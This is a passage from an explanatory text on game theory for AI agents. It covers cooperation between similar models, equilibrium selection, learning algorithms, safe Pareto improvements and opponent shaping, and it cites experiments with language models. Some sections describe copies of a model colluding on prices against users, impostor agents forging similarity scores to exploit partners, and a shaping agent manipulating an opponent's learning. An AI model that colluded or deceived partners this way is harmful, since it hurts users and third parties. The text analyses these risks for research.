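When *b* is 0, the partner never follows, and the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the partner always follows, so the agents play whichever shared strategy is best for both. With the experiment's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when *b* is below one half, and mutual cooperation is the only one above it.

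The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a less simple result. The table shows what an agent would expect from switching completely to the other action.

| Similarity | Switching to defection, from mutual cooperation (3) | Switching to cooperation, from mutual defection (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 | 0 |
| **0.25** | 4 | 0.75 |
| **0.5** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **0.75** | 2 | 2.25 |
| **1** | 1 | 3 |

If agents can only switch completely, mutual cooperation is stable when similarity is at least 1/2, and mutual defection is stable when similarity is at most 1/3. Neither is stable between those values.

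But the definition also allows an agent to switch to a random mixture of actions, which can raise its expected payoff even when switching completely to defection would lower it. Suppose that similarity is 0.6 and both agents cooperate. Switching completely to defection would lower the agent's expected payoff from 3 to 2.6, but defecting just 10% of the time would raise it to about 3.01. Even if the partner makes the same switch, the two draw their actions separately, so they rarely defect in the same round. When mixtures are allowed, mutual cooperation is stable only if the similarity *b* is at least two thirds, and mutual defection only if it is at most one quarter. Between those values, both agents cooperate with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is two thirds when *b* is 0.5.

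In the public goods game with seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns (1.6/7) × (1 + 6*b*) to an agent that reasons this way, so contributing pays when *b* is above about 0.56. Contributing would also be worthwhile for a principal that valued someone else's token at more than about 0.56 of its own. A selfish agent with similar partners therefore behaves as if it cared about them.

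A similarity score doesn't determine *b* by itself, because agents can interpret it differently. With the experiment's payoffs, a model should cooperate at scores above 50% if it expects its partner either to follow its choice or to defect regardless. If it expects the partner either to follow its choice or to do the opposite, it should cooperate only above 75%. Claude's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 match the second interpretation. Such differences may help explain why the models switched at different scores.

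Kundu and colleagues offer the equilibrium as a description of how models behave and don't claim that an ideal agent would reason this way. A causal reasoner would defect at any level of similarity.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might also infer from experience how similar its partner is to itself. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. A standard learning agent has beliefs about its surroundings and treats its own choice as separate from them. A self-predicting agent has beliefs about whole worlds that include both itself and its partner. When it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to the worlds in which it cooperates, and in many of those a similar partner cooperates too. The two choices are linked only in the agent's beliefs, since neither causes the other within any of these worlds.

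In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so neither fears retaliation. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Suppose each starts with a 20% belief that its partner is a copy, and otherwise treats the partner's strategy as a random draw. A copy always matches the agent's moves, while an unrelated partner would match them only by chance, so every matching round strengthens the agent's belief that its partner is a copy. The chances in the second column below are made up for illustration.

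| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that a random strategy would have defected every time | Belief that the partner is a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 20% | Defect |
| **1** | 50% | 33% | Defect |
| **2** | 30% | 45% | Defect |
| **3** | 20% | 56% | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fourth round, when the belief passes one half, and they cooperate forever after.

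Whether this happens depends on the agents' initial beliefs. If 30% of random strategies defect forever, the belief never rises above about 45%, and the two identical agents never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a strong initial belief in similarity, because a world with two identical agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight.

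Experience may never correct a wrong belief of this kind, because once both agents always cooperate, neither learns whether its partner would have defected alongside it. Meulemans and colleagues warn that a self-predicting agent can also take any change in its own behavior as a sign that it lives in a bad world, and so never try the change.

The most general agents in this theory cannot run on any computer, and it is an open question how well the results hold for approximations of them. Real models provide some evidence. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on foundation models consistently converged to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when the agents planned ahead optimally. They attribute this to agents inferring that their partners behave like them.

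### When copies fail together

Because copies of a model tend to act alike, they can also make the same harmful choice at the same time. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents that could communicate played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Anthropic didn't publish the number of runs or the models involved, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. But its agents also converged in other tasks. For example, when 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because their contexts will differ, but still to act more alike than people would.

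Synchronized failures are dangerous even if each agent fails no more often. Suppose that each of the seven agents in the public goods game has a 10% chance of withholding its 20 tokens in any round. Each agent that withholds reduces the group's total by 12 tokens, so the average loss is 8.4 tokens per round whether or not the agents act alike. But all seven withhold in one round out of ten if they always choose alike, compared with one in ten million if they choose independently.

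Cooperation between copies can also hurt outsiders. In the market with three possible prices, a seller whose rival always matches it would earn $23.4, $30.4 or $33.7 per 100 customers, depending on the price. It would choose the most profitable price, $1.90, even though that price is dominated. The sellers wouldn't need to exchange messages or threaten a price war. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. Learners that avoid dominated prices would still stop choosing $1.90, because they evaluate each price against what the rival actually charged.

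### Can an agent verify that its partner is similar?

Whether an agent should cooperate because of a similarity score depends on what the score measures. Kundu and colleagues tested how models handle this by telling them that the score came from a particular benchmark. In two cases, the benchmark was a series of coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

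Similarity scores from real models have problems too. Kundu and colleagues scored the similarity of five models both by the share of questions that two models answered identically and by a model's own judgment after reading the other's answers and explanations. The models then played each other with these scores. The table shows how much of the gain from mutual cooperation they recovered on average.

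| Source of the questions | Score from matching answers | Score from a model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 73% | 73% |
| **Personality test** | 71% | 63% |
| **Decision theory problems** | 43% | 55% |
| **Expert-level exam** | 2% | 62% |

The models' exam answers differed so much that scores based on them led to almost no cooperation. But the models judged themselves to be similar after reading each other's explanations.

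A high average payoff doesn't show that the agents were right to trust these scores. Apart from the scores based on matching exam answers, every pair of models scored between 62% and 99%. This includes pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every level of similarity in the first experiment. If a high score leads a partner to cooperate with a model that defects, the partner gets 0 and the defector gets 3.

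A dishonest partner could exploit this. Suppose a partner with a high score is a true copy with probability *g*, and otherwise an impostor that always defects. With the usual payoffs, an evidential agent expects 3*g* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if *g* is above one third. But an impostor earns 5 from every agent it fools, which gives others a reason to forge scores too. If forging is easy, *g* will probably fall until the score is no longer worth trusting. Kundu and colleagues advise against using signals in deployment that agents cannot verify.

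Two agents running the same model are exact copies only if they also share the same numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. An agent can't confirm this from the model's name, and an owner can change the instructions in secret. Reading the partner's full code is rarely practical, because a model would have to process another model at least as large as itself.

Testing the partner in the same kind of game is more informative than comparing exam answers, but an impostor that recognizes the test can cooperate until it is over. A record of past play has the same weakness. In the example of the self-predicting agents, an impostor could defect for three rounds, as a copy would, and defect again in the fourth when the agent first cooperates. The agent would then know its partner isn't a copy and go back to defecting, so it would lose only one point. The agent could lose much more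 if the impostor waited for a round with higher stakes.

A more reliable check would be a certificate from the company hosting both agents, confirming that their models, software and instructions match. But a host that both sides trust this much could often also enforce a contract between them. If the contract's penalty for defecting is large enough, cooperation becomes strictly dominant, even if the agents are dissimilar or use different decision theories.

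## What can an agent fall back on when no action is dominant?

An agent with no dominant action and no enforceable contract can try to guarantee itself a minimum payoff, play its part in an equilibrium, or follow a convention that it hopes the other agent shares. Each approach works in some games and fails in others, as the four games below show. The agent's payoff is listed first.

| Game | Both choose A | Agent A, other B | Agent B, other A | Both choose B |
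|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** (A: stag, B: hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **Chicken** (A: straight, B: swerve) | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Road without rules** (A: left, B: right) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Matching pennies** (A: heads, B: tails) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In matching pennies, the agent and another player each show a coin. The agent wins if the coins match and loses if they differ.

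The agent's best action depends on the other agent in all four games. If the other hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is better only when *p* is above three quarters. In chicken, going straight is better when the probability that the other driver swerves is above one third. On the road and in matching pennies, the agent should copy the other's more likely choice.

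### A guaranteed minimum

A *maximin strategy* is the strategy with the best worst case. To find it, the agent works out the lowest expected payoff that each strategy could yield, whatever the others do, and picks the strategy for which this is highest. That payoff is the agent's *security level*:

security level = max over *s* of [min over *b* of *u*(*s*, *b*)],

where *s* is the agent's strategy, which may be random, and *b* is what the others do.

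Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. It uses only the agent's own payoffs, so it needs no model of anyone else. It also picks a strictly dominant action whenever there is one, because an action that beats every alternative whatever the others do also has the best worst case. In a single round, an agent that always plays maximin therefore loses nothing in games with a strictly dominant action.

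| Game | Maximin strategy | Security level | Payoff if both use maximin | Most that both could average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | Hare | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Chicken** | Swerve | 1 | 2 | 2.5, by taking turns |
| **Road** | Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Matching pennies** | Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent's own payoffs are identical on the road and in matching pennies, so maximin recommends the same coin flip in both. In matching pennies, this is the best the agent can do against a capable opponent, who can hold it to 0.5 by flipping a coin too. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game, the most that one side can guarantee itself is also the least that the other side can hold it to. Matching pennies becomes zero-sum if we subtract 0.5 from every payoff. On the road, the other driver wants to coordinate, so if the agent treats it as an adversary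 and flips a coin, both drivers get only half of what they could.

Maximin can be too cautious even in a zero-sum game. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, always showing heads earns 0.7, while the maximin strategy of flipping a coin earns 0.5. Maximin also ignores how much the agent could gain. If catching a stag together were worth 100 and hunting one alone were worth 2.9, a maximin agent would still hunt hare for a payoff of 3.

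### Which equilibrium?

An agent could instead play its strategy from a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, this guarantees a minimum payoff even if the other player deviates, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, so designers can build a strong player without considering who its opponent will be. Other games may have many incompatible equilibria.

In the stag hunt, an agent that aims for the stag equilibrium while its partner aims for the hare equilibrium gets 0, 3 less than its security level. In chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight, and they crash if each pursues its preferred equilibrium. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight two thirds of the time, but each then averages only 1.33, and they crash in four rounds out of nine.

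John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance* as a way to choose between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, the agent assumes that the other agent is equally likely to take either action and picks its best response. In the stag hunt, stag averages 2 under this assumption and hare yields 3, so the hare equilibrium is risk dominant. If a hare were worth only 1, the stag equilibrium would be risk dominant, but a maximin agent would still choose hare.

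More generally, for each equilibrium we multiply the losses each player would take by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the stag hunt, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare.

Risk dominance doesn't help in the other three games. In the road game, the product of the two drivers' losses from deviating is 1 at both equilibria. In chicken, the driver that goes straight would lose 2 by deviating and the one that swerves would lose 1, so the product is 2 whichever driver goes straight. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so there are no others to compare it with.

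Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should use risk dominance even when it gives an answer. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten recommended the stag equilibrium because it is better for both players, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Risk dominance assumes that a partner is equally likely to choose either action, which is a crude opponent model. An agent with good reason to think that 90% of its partners hunt stag should hunt stag too, for an average payoff of 3.6.

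### Signals and conventions

The two drivers can solve their problem with a shared signal, such as a sign that shows both of them "left" or "right" at random. If each expects the other to obey, neither gains by disobeying, and both earn 1 in every round. In chicken, a traffic light can give one driver green and the other red, each equally often. The driver with the red light obeys because swerving earns 1 and going straight would earn 0. Each driver averages 2.5, almost twice as much as in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

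In the stag hunt, an agent should follow a signal to hunt stag only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will too. In matching pennies, a shared signal is useless because anything that helps one player hurts the other.

Someone has to provide the signal, and both agents have to see it and interpret it the same way. Agents that can communicate may not need one. If they want the same outcome, one can announce its action and the other can choose a compatible one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that coordination failures will persist mainly where communication is too slow or requires too many resources, as in a split-second decision on the road.

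A convention can replace a signal, but only among agents that share it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* demonstrates this with two GPT-3.5 models given extra training on different traffic rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the US, and the other learned to pull over to the left, which the experiment used as the Indian rule. In the experiment, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A separate model described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action such as "move to right lane."

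| Pair of drivers | Runs in which they blocked the ambulance |
|---|---|
| **One with US training, one with Indian training** | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| **Two models without the extra training** | 2 of 40 (5%) |

Each model followed a rule that works where everyone follows it. A developer who tested the US model only with other US models would probably have found no problem. The experiment did not pair two US models, so it could not show whether the mismatch caused all the failures. The researchers also caution that their simple setup, which lacked complex sensors and continuous steering, may not reflect real driving.

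In the road game, always keeping left beats the coin flip if more than half of the drivers the agent meets also keep left. The agent therefore needs to know which side most drivers keep to, but it doesn't need to predict what each one will do.

### Equilibria in learning algorithms

Researchers have built these ideas into Q-learning, the algorithm that the colluding sellers used. The ordinary version judges the next state by its best action, which is unreliable if that action's payoff also depends on what another agent does there. Equilibrium-based algorithms instead keep a score for each combination of the agents' actions and treat the scores in each state as the payoffs of a small game. After each step, they move the score of the combination just played toward

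reward + δ × the value of the game in the next state,

where δ is the discount factor. The algorithms differ in how they define the value of that game:

- *Minimax-Q* uses the agent's security level.
- *Nash-Q* uses the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, so the agent also has to estimate the other agents' scores.
- *Correlated-Q* uses its payoff in a correlated equilibrium, the kind that a traffic light can create.

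The table shows the targets when δ is 0.9, the immediate reward is 0, and the next state is one of the four games. The correlated-Q targets also assume that the algorithm picks the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff and that, in chicken, a fair light splits that payoff equally.

| Next state | Minimax-Q | Nash-Q, depending on the equilibrium | Correlated-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | 2.7 | 3.6 or 2.7 | 3.6 |
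| **Chicken** | 0.9 | 3.6, 1.2 or 0.9 | 2.25 |
| **Road** | 0.45 | 0.9 or 0.45 | 0.9 |
| **Matching pennies** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Minimax-Q works well in the setting Littman designed it for. His 1994 paper, *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested it on a simple two-player soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, while the Q-learning policies won none. Q-learning settles on one action in each situation, so a challenger can learn to predict and block its attacks. A perfect minimax policy would have broken even, so the training had not fully converged.

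A test against a single familiar opponent would have been misleading. One of the Q-learning policies won 76% of its games against a player that Littman had programmed by hand, compared with 54% for the better minimax-Q policy. The Q-learning policy had happened to learn a perfect defense against that player.

Nash-Q is less reliable when there are several equilibria. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, agents that used it always converged in a grid game with one set of equilibrium scores, but sometimes failed to in another that had three. They still found a jointly optimal path more often than ordinary Q-learners did. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) found experimentally that Correlated-Q learned correlated equilibria on a standard set of games, but they proved convergence only for certain variants, and only when the agents' interests are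 either completely opposed or identical.

### When a small error changes the equilibrium

Learned scores always contain some error, and a tiny error can change which equilibrium an algorithm selects. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each receive 1 if both choose the first action, *x* if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Standard selection rules, including risk dominance, pick the first action when *x* is below 1 and the second when it is above 1. If one agent estimates *x* at 0.99 and the other at 1.01, they choose different actions and get 0, although their estimates differ by only 0.02. A dominant action still appears dominant if the errors are less than half of its smallest advantage over any other action.

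Gonzales and colleagues replace exact best responses with smoother ones, so that an agent favors better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. They also make the agents risk-averse about what their partners will do. With enough smoothing, the game has only one equilibrium, which changes gradually with the payoffs.

However, smoothing also makes the agents coordinate less often. Suppose each agent in this example chooses an action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's expected payoff. When *x* rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the probability of the first action falls by only about half a percentage point. But that probability stays close to 50%, so the agents coordinate only about half the time and earn about 0.5 instead of 1. Less smoothing would let them coordinate more often, but too little would bring back the multiple equilibria.

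In experiments, risk aversion made agents less dependent on a particular partner. One test was a stag hunt played on a grid, with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Neither action is risk-dominant at these payoffs, because both average 2 against a partner that is equally likely to choose either. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stag, with returns near 60. When the researchers made partners act unpredictably, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But stag hunters that lost half of their return would still earn about 30, more than hare hunters that lost nothing.

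The advantage was clearer in Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a small kitchen. When partners took a fixed action 30% of the time instead of following their training, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their performance, while agents trained with a Nash-based algorithm kept less than 40%.

### Combining the fallbacks

An agent that meets the same partner many times can try several approaches and keep maximin in reserve. In 2004, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three standards for an agent in a repeated two-player game:

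- **Targeted optimality:** against a chosen class of opponents, its average payoff is close to that of a best response.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns about as much as in an efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. If there are several, the standard uses the one that pays the agent least.
- **Safety:** against any opponent, its average payoff is at least close to its security level.

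The agent must meet these standards with high probability within a reasonable number of rounds. Compatibility requires a payoff of about 4 in the stag hunt and 1 on the road, both higher than the maximin payoff. In chicken it requires only 1, which equals the maximin payoff.

Powers and Shoham also designed an algorithm that meets all three standards when the target class consists of *stationary* opponents, which choose from the same probabilities in every round. It assumes that the agent knows both players' payoffs, and it works as follows:

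1. Start with a "bully" strategy, the commitment that would earn the most if the opponent gave its best response. In chicken, this means going straight.
2. If bullying earns less than it should, switch at random moments to a best response to the opponent's past play.
3. After this trial period, play a best response if the opponent appears stationary. Otherwise, if the agent is still bullying and this is working, keep bullying. If not, respond to the opponent's recent play.
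4. Whenever the average payoff falls too far below the security level, play maximin for a while.

When two copies play chicken, both start by going straight and crash. Because they switch at random moments, one is likely to swerve before the other. The one that swerves then gets 1 per round while the other gets 4.

Powers and Shoham ran a tournament between their algorithm and ten other strategies over a wide range of games. Their algorithm had the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. A pure bully strategy did better against the algorithm than the algorithm did against itself, because the algorithm always gives in to a bully. An owner who knew that others used this algorithm would therefore do better to deploy a bully, at least in games like chicken.

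The safety standard also applies only to averages over many rounds, so it doesn't protect a principal who cannot tolerate a single crash. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to (*b*/*e*)³/*d*, where *b* is the range of payoffs, *e* is the allowed shortfall and *d* is the allowed probability of failure. In chicken, with *e* at 0.1 and *d* at 5%, this expression equals 1.28 million, which must still be multiplied by a constant to give the number of rounds, so the guarantee is of little use to an agent that meets a stranger only a few times.

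It also does not cover opponents that reciprocate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, bullying, best responses to past play and maximin all amount to defecting in almost every round. Against tit for tat, the algorithm would earn about 1 per round instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals may be able to make a bad outcome less costly without predicting how their agents will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil reserves. Each sends a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. Bringing an army is strictly dominant, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. The delegates are therefore left with a game much like chicken:

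| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Country refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither side had an army, two competing demands would give each country 1 instead of −3, because there would be no war, and the other payoffs would stay the same. The countries can therefore tell their delegates to leave the armies at home but to treat competing demands as if they were still worth −3. The delegates face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Each country now gets 1 whenever they would have gone to war, and the same payoff as before in all other cases.

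This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played. It depends on the pretend payoff of −3. With the true value of 1, demanding would be strictly dominant, yielding 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 otherwise. Both delegates would then always demand, and a country that would have received 2 under the old instructions would get only 1.

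The instructions must also be public and binding, and each country's must apply only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise a country could send an army against an unarmed neighbor, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the neighbor. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version for programs that can respond to each other's code. If both programs include a renegotiation clause and their default choices would lead to a bad outcome, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

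In the stag hunt, the principals can order both agents to hunt stag, and on the road they can order both to keep left, because these orders give each side its highest possible payoff. In matching pennies, no order can benefit both sides, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Chicken is the hard case because an order to take turns might disappoint a principal who expects its agent to win every time, and because the game has no dominated action that could replace the crash, the way leaving the armies at home replaced the war.

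A recent scheme gets around this by involving an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the players choose between labels such as "straight" and "swerve" that have no effect of their own. The players commit in advance to what they will actually do and pay for each pair of labels. In the version of chicken above, the scheme would work like this:

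1. Whatever the labels, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, which produces a total of 5.
2. The drivers then pay each other so that each ends up with the payoff that the labels would have given it in the original game.
3. They hand any surplus to an outside investor, who bought the right to it before the game. The surplus is 5 if both chose "straight," 1 if both chose "swerve," and 0 otherwise.

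The drivers split the investor's payment equally. If the investor pays 0.10, each driver is 0.05 better off whatever labels they choose, and nobody crashes. An investor who expects each driver to choose "straight" independently with probability 2/3 should value the surplus at about 2.33. Only the investor has to predict how the drivers will play. The investor must not be able to influence their choices, and the drivers must not learn the price until they have chosen, because the price could reveal what the investor expects. The parties must also be able to transfer payoffs, for example as money.

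Principals may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common. But payments also tended to make the improvements harder to agree on, because they can shift the gains from one side to the other.

The schemes for the two countries and the two drivers both assume that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or in the scale of their payoffs. This is doubtful for language models. Their cooperation depended on the scale of the payoffs in tests by Huynh and colleagues, and on the story around the game in tests by Cobben and colleagues. A delegate told to leave the army at home might make demands more freely because the situation sounds less dangerous. The principals can test for this by having their delegates play both versions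 many times. If the delegates demand more often in the unarmed version, a country could end up worse off than under the original instructions.

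## What does modelling the other agents add, and what does it risk?

A maximin agent in the stag hunt earns 3 points a day from hares, even if its partner has gone after the stag every day for a year. With an *opponent model*, a prediction of what another agent will do, wants or is learning, the agent would join its partner and earn 4. But if the agent goes after the stag and the partner doesn't, the agent gets nothing.

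### Kinds of opponent model

The simplest opponent models count past actions, as fictitious play does, and treat each action's share as its probability in the next round. This requires no theory about the partner. But old rounds have the same weight as recent ones, so the model adapts slowly when the partner's behaviour changes.

An agent can also model its partner by inferring the partner's type or goal. It starts with a list of possibilities, such as "reciprocates" and "always defects," and raises the probability of those that best predicted what the partner did. If the agent knows the partner's goal, it can predict what the partner will do in new situations.

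Other models represent how the partner reasons. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, and players at higher levels respond to the levels below them. According to research cited in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), people usually reason only a few levels deep, and less deeply when they expect inexperienced opponents.

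Finally, a model can predict how the partner learns. An agent with such a model can choose actions to influence what the partner learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*.

### Updating a belief in the stag hunt

Suppose partners in the stag hunt are either bold or cautious. Bold partners hunt stag on 90% of days and cautious ones on 20%. If the agent thinks both types are equally likely, it expects its partner to hunt stag with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if this probability is above 75%, so the agent hunts hare.

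If the partner hunts stag that day, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

probability of a bold partner = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%.

The chance that the partner will hunt stag tomorrow is now 77%, so the agent should hunt stag too. Stag is the agent's best response when that chance is above about 75%, which requires the probability of a bold partner to be above about 79% (0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75). If the partner hunts hare the next day, the probability of a bold partner falls to 36%, and the agent goes back to hunting hare.

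An agent that only counts would take longer. If it starts as though it had already seen one stag day and one hare day, it needs to see three more stag days before its estimate rises above 75%. The agent with two types learns faster because it assumes its partner is either bold or cautious, but that assumption may be wrong. A partner that alternates between stag and hare is neither. After seeing a stag on the first day, the agent would hunt stag alone on the second day and get nothing. It would then hunt hare forever for 3 points a day, although an agent that noticed the pattern could average 3.5.

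The agent also has to see what its partner does. Hunting hare gives a payoff of 3 whatever the partner does, so an agent that hunts hare and observes only its own payoff learns nothing about its partner.

Even accurate predictions can keep two agents in a bad outcome if they come true only because both agents act on them. If both start with the 55% estimate, both hunt hare on the first day. Each then becomes more confident that the other is cautious, so they hunt hare forever.

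### Waiting to see what the partner does

An agent can sometimes wait and watch instead of relying on a prediction. A *conditional plan* is a plan whose later steps depend on what the other agents do. Suppose the partner sets off first. The agent can give up 0.2 points to wait, see which way the partner goes, and then hunt the same animal. It misreads the partner's direction 10% of the time.

In general, if the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, waiting costs *c*, and the agent misreads the partner with probability *m*, the plan is worth

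*p*(4 − *m*) + 3(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) − *c*.

Misreading a stag hunter costs the agent only 1 point, because it still catches a hare. Misreading a hare hunter costs 3.

| Chance that the partner hunts stag | Always hunt stag | Always hunt hare | Wait, then match the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0.80 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| **60%** | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.22 |
| **95%** | 3.80 | 3.00 | 3.64 |

When the partner has a 60% chance of being a stag hunter, waiting beats both fixed plans. With these numbers, waiting is the best plan whenever that chance is between about 42% and 89%. Outside that range, the agent is already sure enough of what the partner will do to act without waiting. At 60%, waiting would no longer beat hunting hare if the agent misread its partner more than 22% of the time.

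A partner that knows about the plan may change its own behavior. If the partner hunts stag, the agent will join it 90% of the time, so the partner expects 3.6 points instead of 3 from a hare. The plan therefore works like a commitment and gives the partner a reason to hunt stag. In chicken, the agent does worse if its plan is known. The other driver can safely go straight, knowing that the agent will wait and react, which leaves the agent with 1 point. If both hunters wait for each other to set off, each is worse off for waiting and learns nothing.

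### Shaping how a partner learns

A *naive learner* adjusts its strategy as though the other agent's strategy will stay the same, so two naive learners usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an algorithm that looks one step further ahead. Their algorithm, LOLA, assumes that the partner is about to make a naive learning step. If *V*₁ is the agent's long-run payoff and θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two strategies, a naive learner tries to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), while LOLA tries to increase

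*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next change. This change depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. For example, an agent that answers defection with defection makes cooperating more profitable for its partner, whose next step will then be toward cooperation.

With payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of naive learners −1.98. The LOLA agents mostly learned to play tit for tat.

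Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. The table shows the row learner's average payoff.

| | Other is naive | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA is therefore the strictly dominant choice for an owner choosing between these two learning rules, and both owners get their best result if both choose it. This may not hold if owners have more rules to choose from. Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary using a broader search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

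In these experiments, LOLA could read the parameters of its partner's strategy, which an agent among strangers cannot do. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA without that access in a game where agents collect red and blue coins, and taking a coin of the other agent's color hurts that agent. LOLA agents with access took coins of their own color about 80% of the time. Agents that had to estimate the partner's strategy from its behavior did so about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from taking every coin.

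LOLA's model is also wrong when both agents use LOLA, since neither is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt itself.

### Shapers that exploit learners

Later methods don't need LOLA's access to the partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested one such method with copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, playing 20-round games. An ordinary learner updated its model after every game, while the shaper updated only after five games and saw a running tally of all the moves so far. The shaper's training therefore rewarded it for the long-term effects of its moves on the other agent's learning.

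| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies (1 for a win, −1 for a loss)** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, two ordinary learners always settled into an equilibrium where one driver went straight and the other swerved, for payoffs of about 3 and 1 respectively. Either learner could get the better payoff, so each averaged 2. The shaper went straight early in training and got the better payoff every time.

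The Prisoner's Dilemma result is worse for the opponent, which could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often but still enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally even less. This would not have worked on an opponent that stuck to its dominant action, or on one that fell back on maximin after poor results, as Powers and Shoham's algorithm does.

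Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare, but pairs with a shaper consistently settled on stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, whose moves were single words, so the results may not carry over to larger models that can talk to each other.

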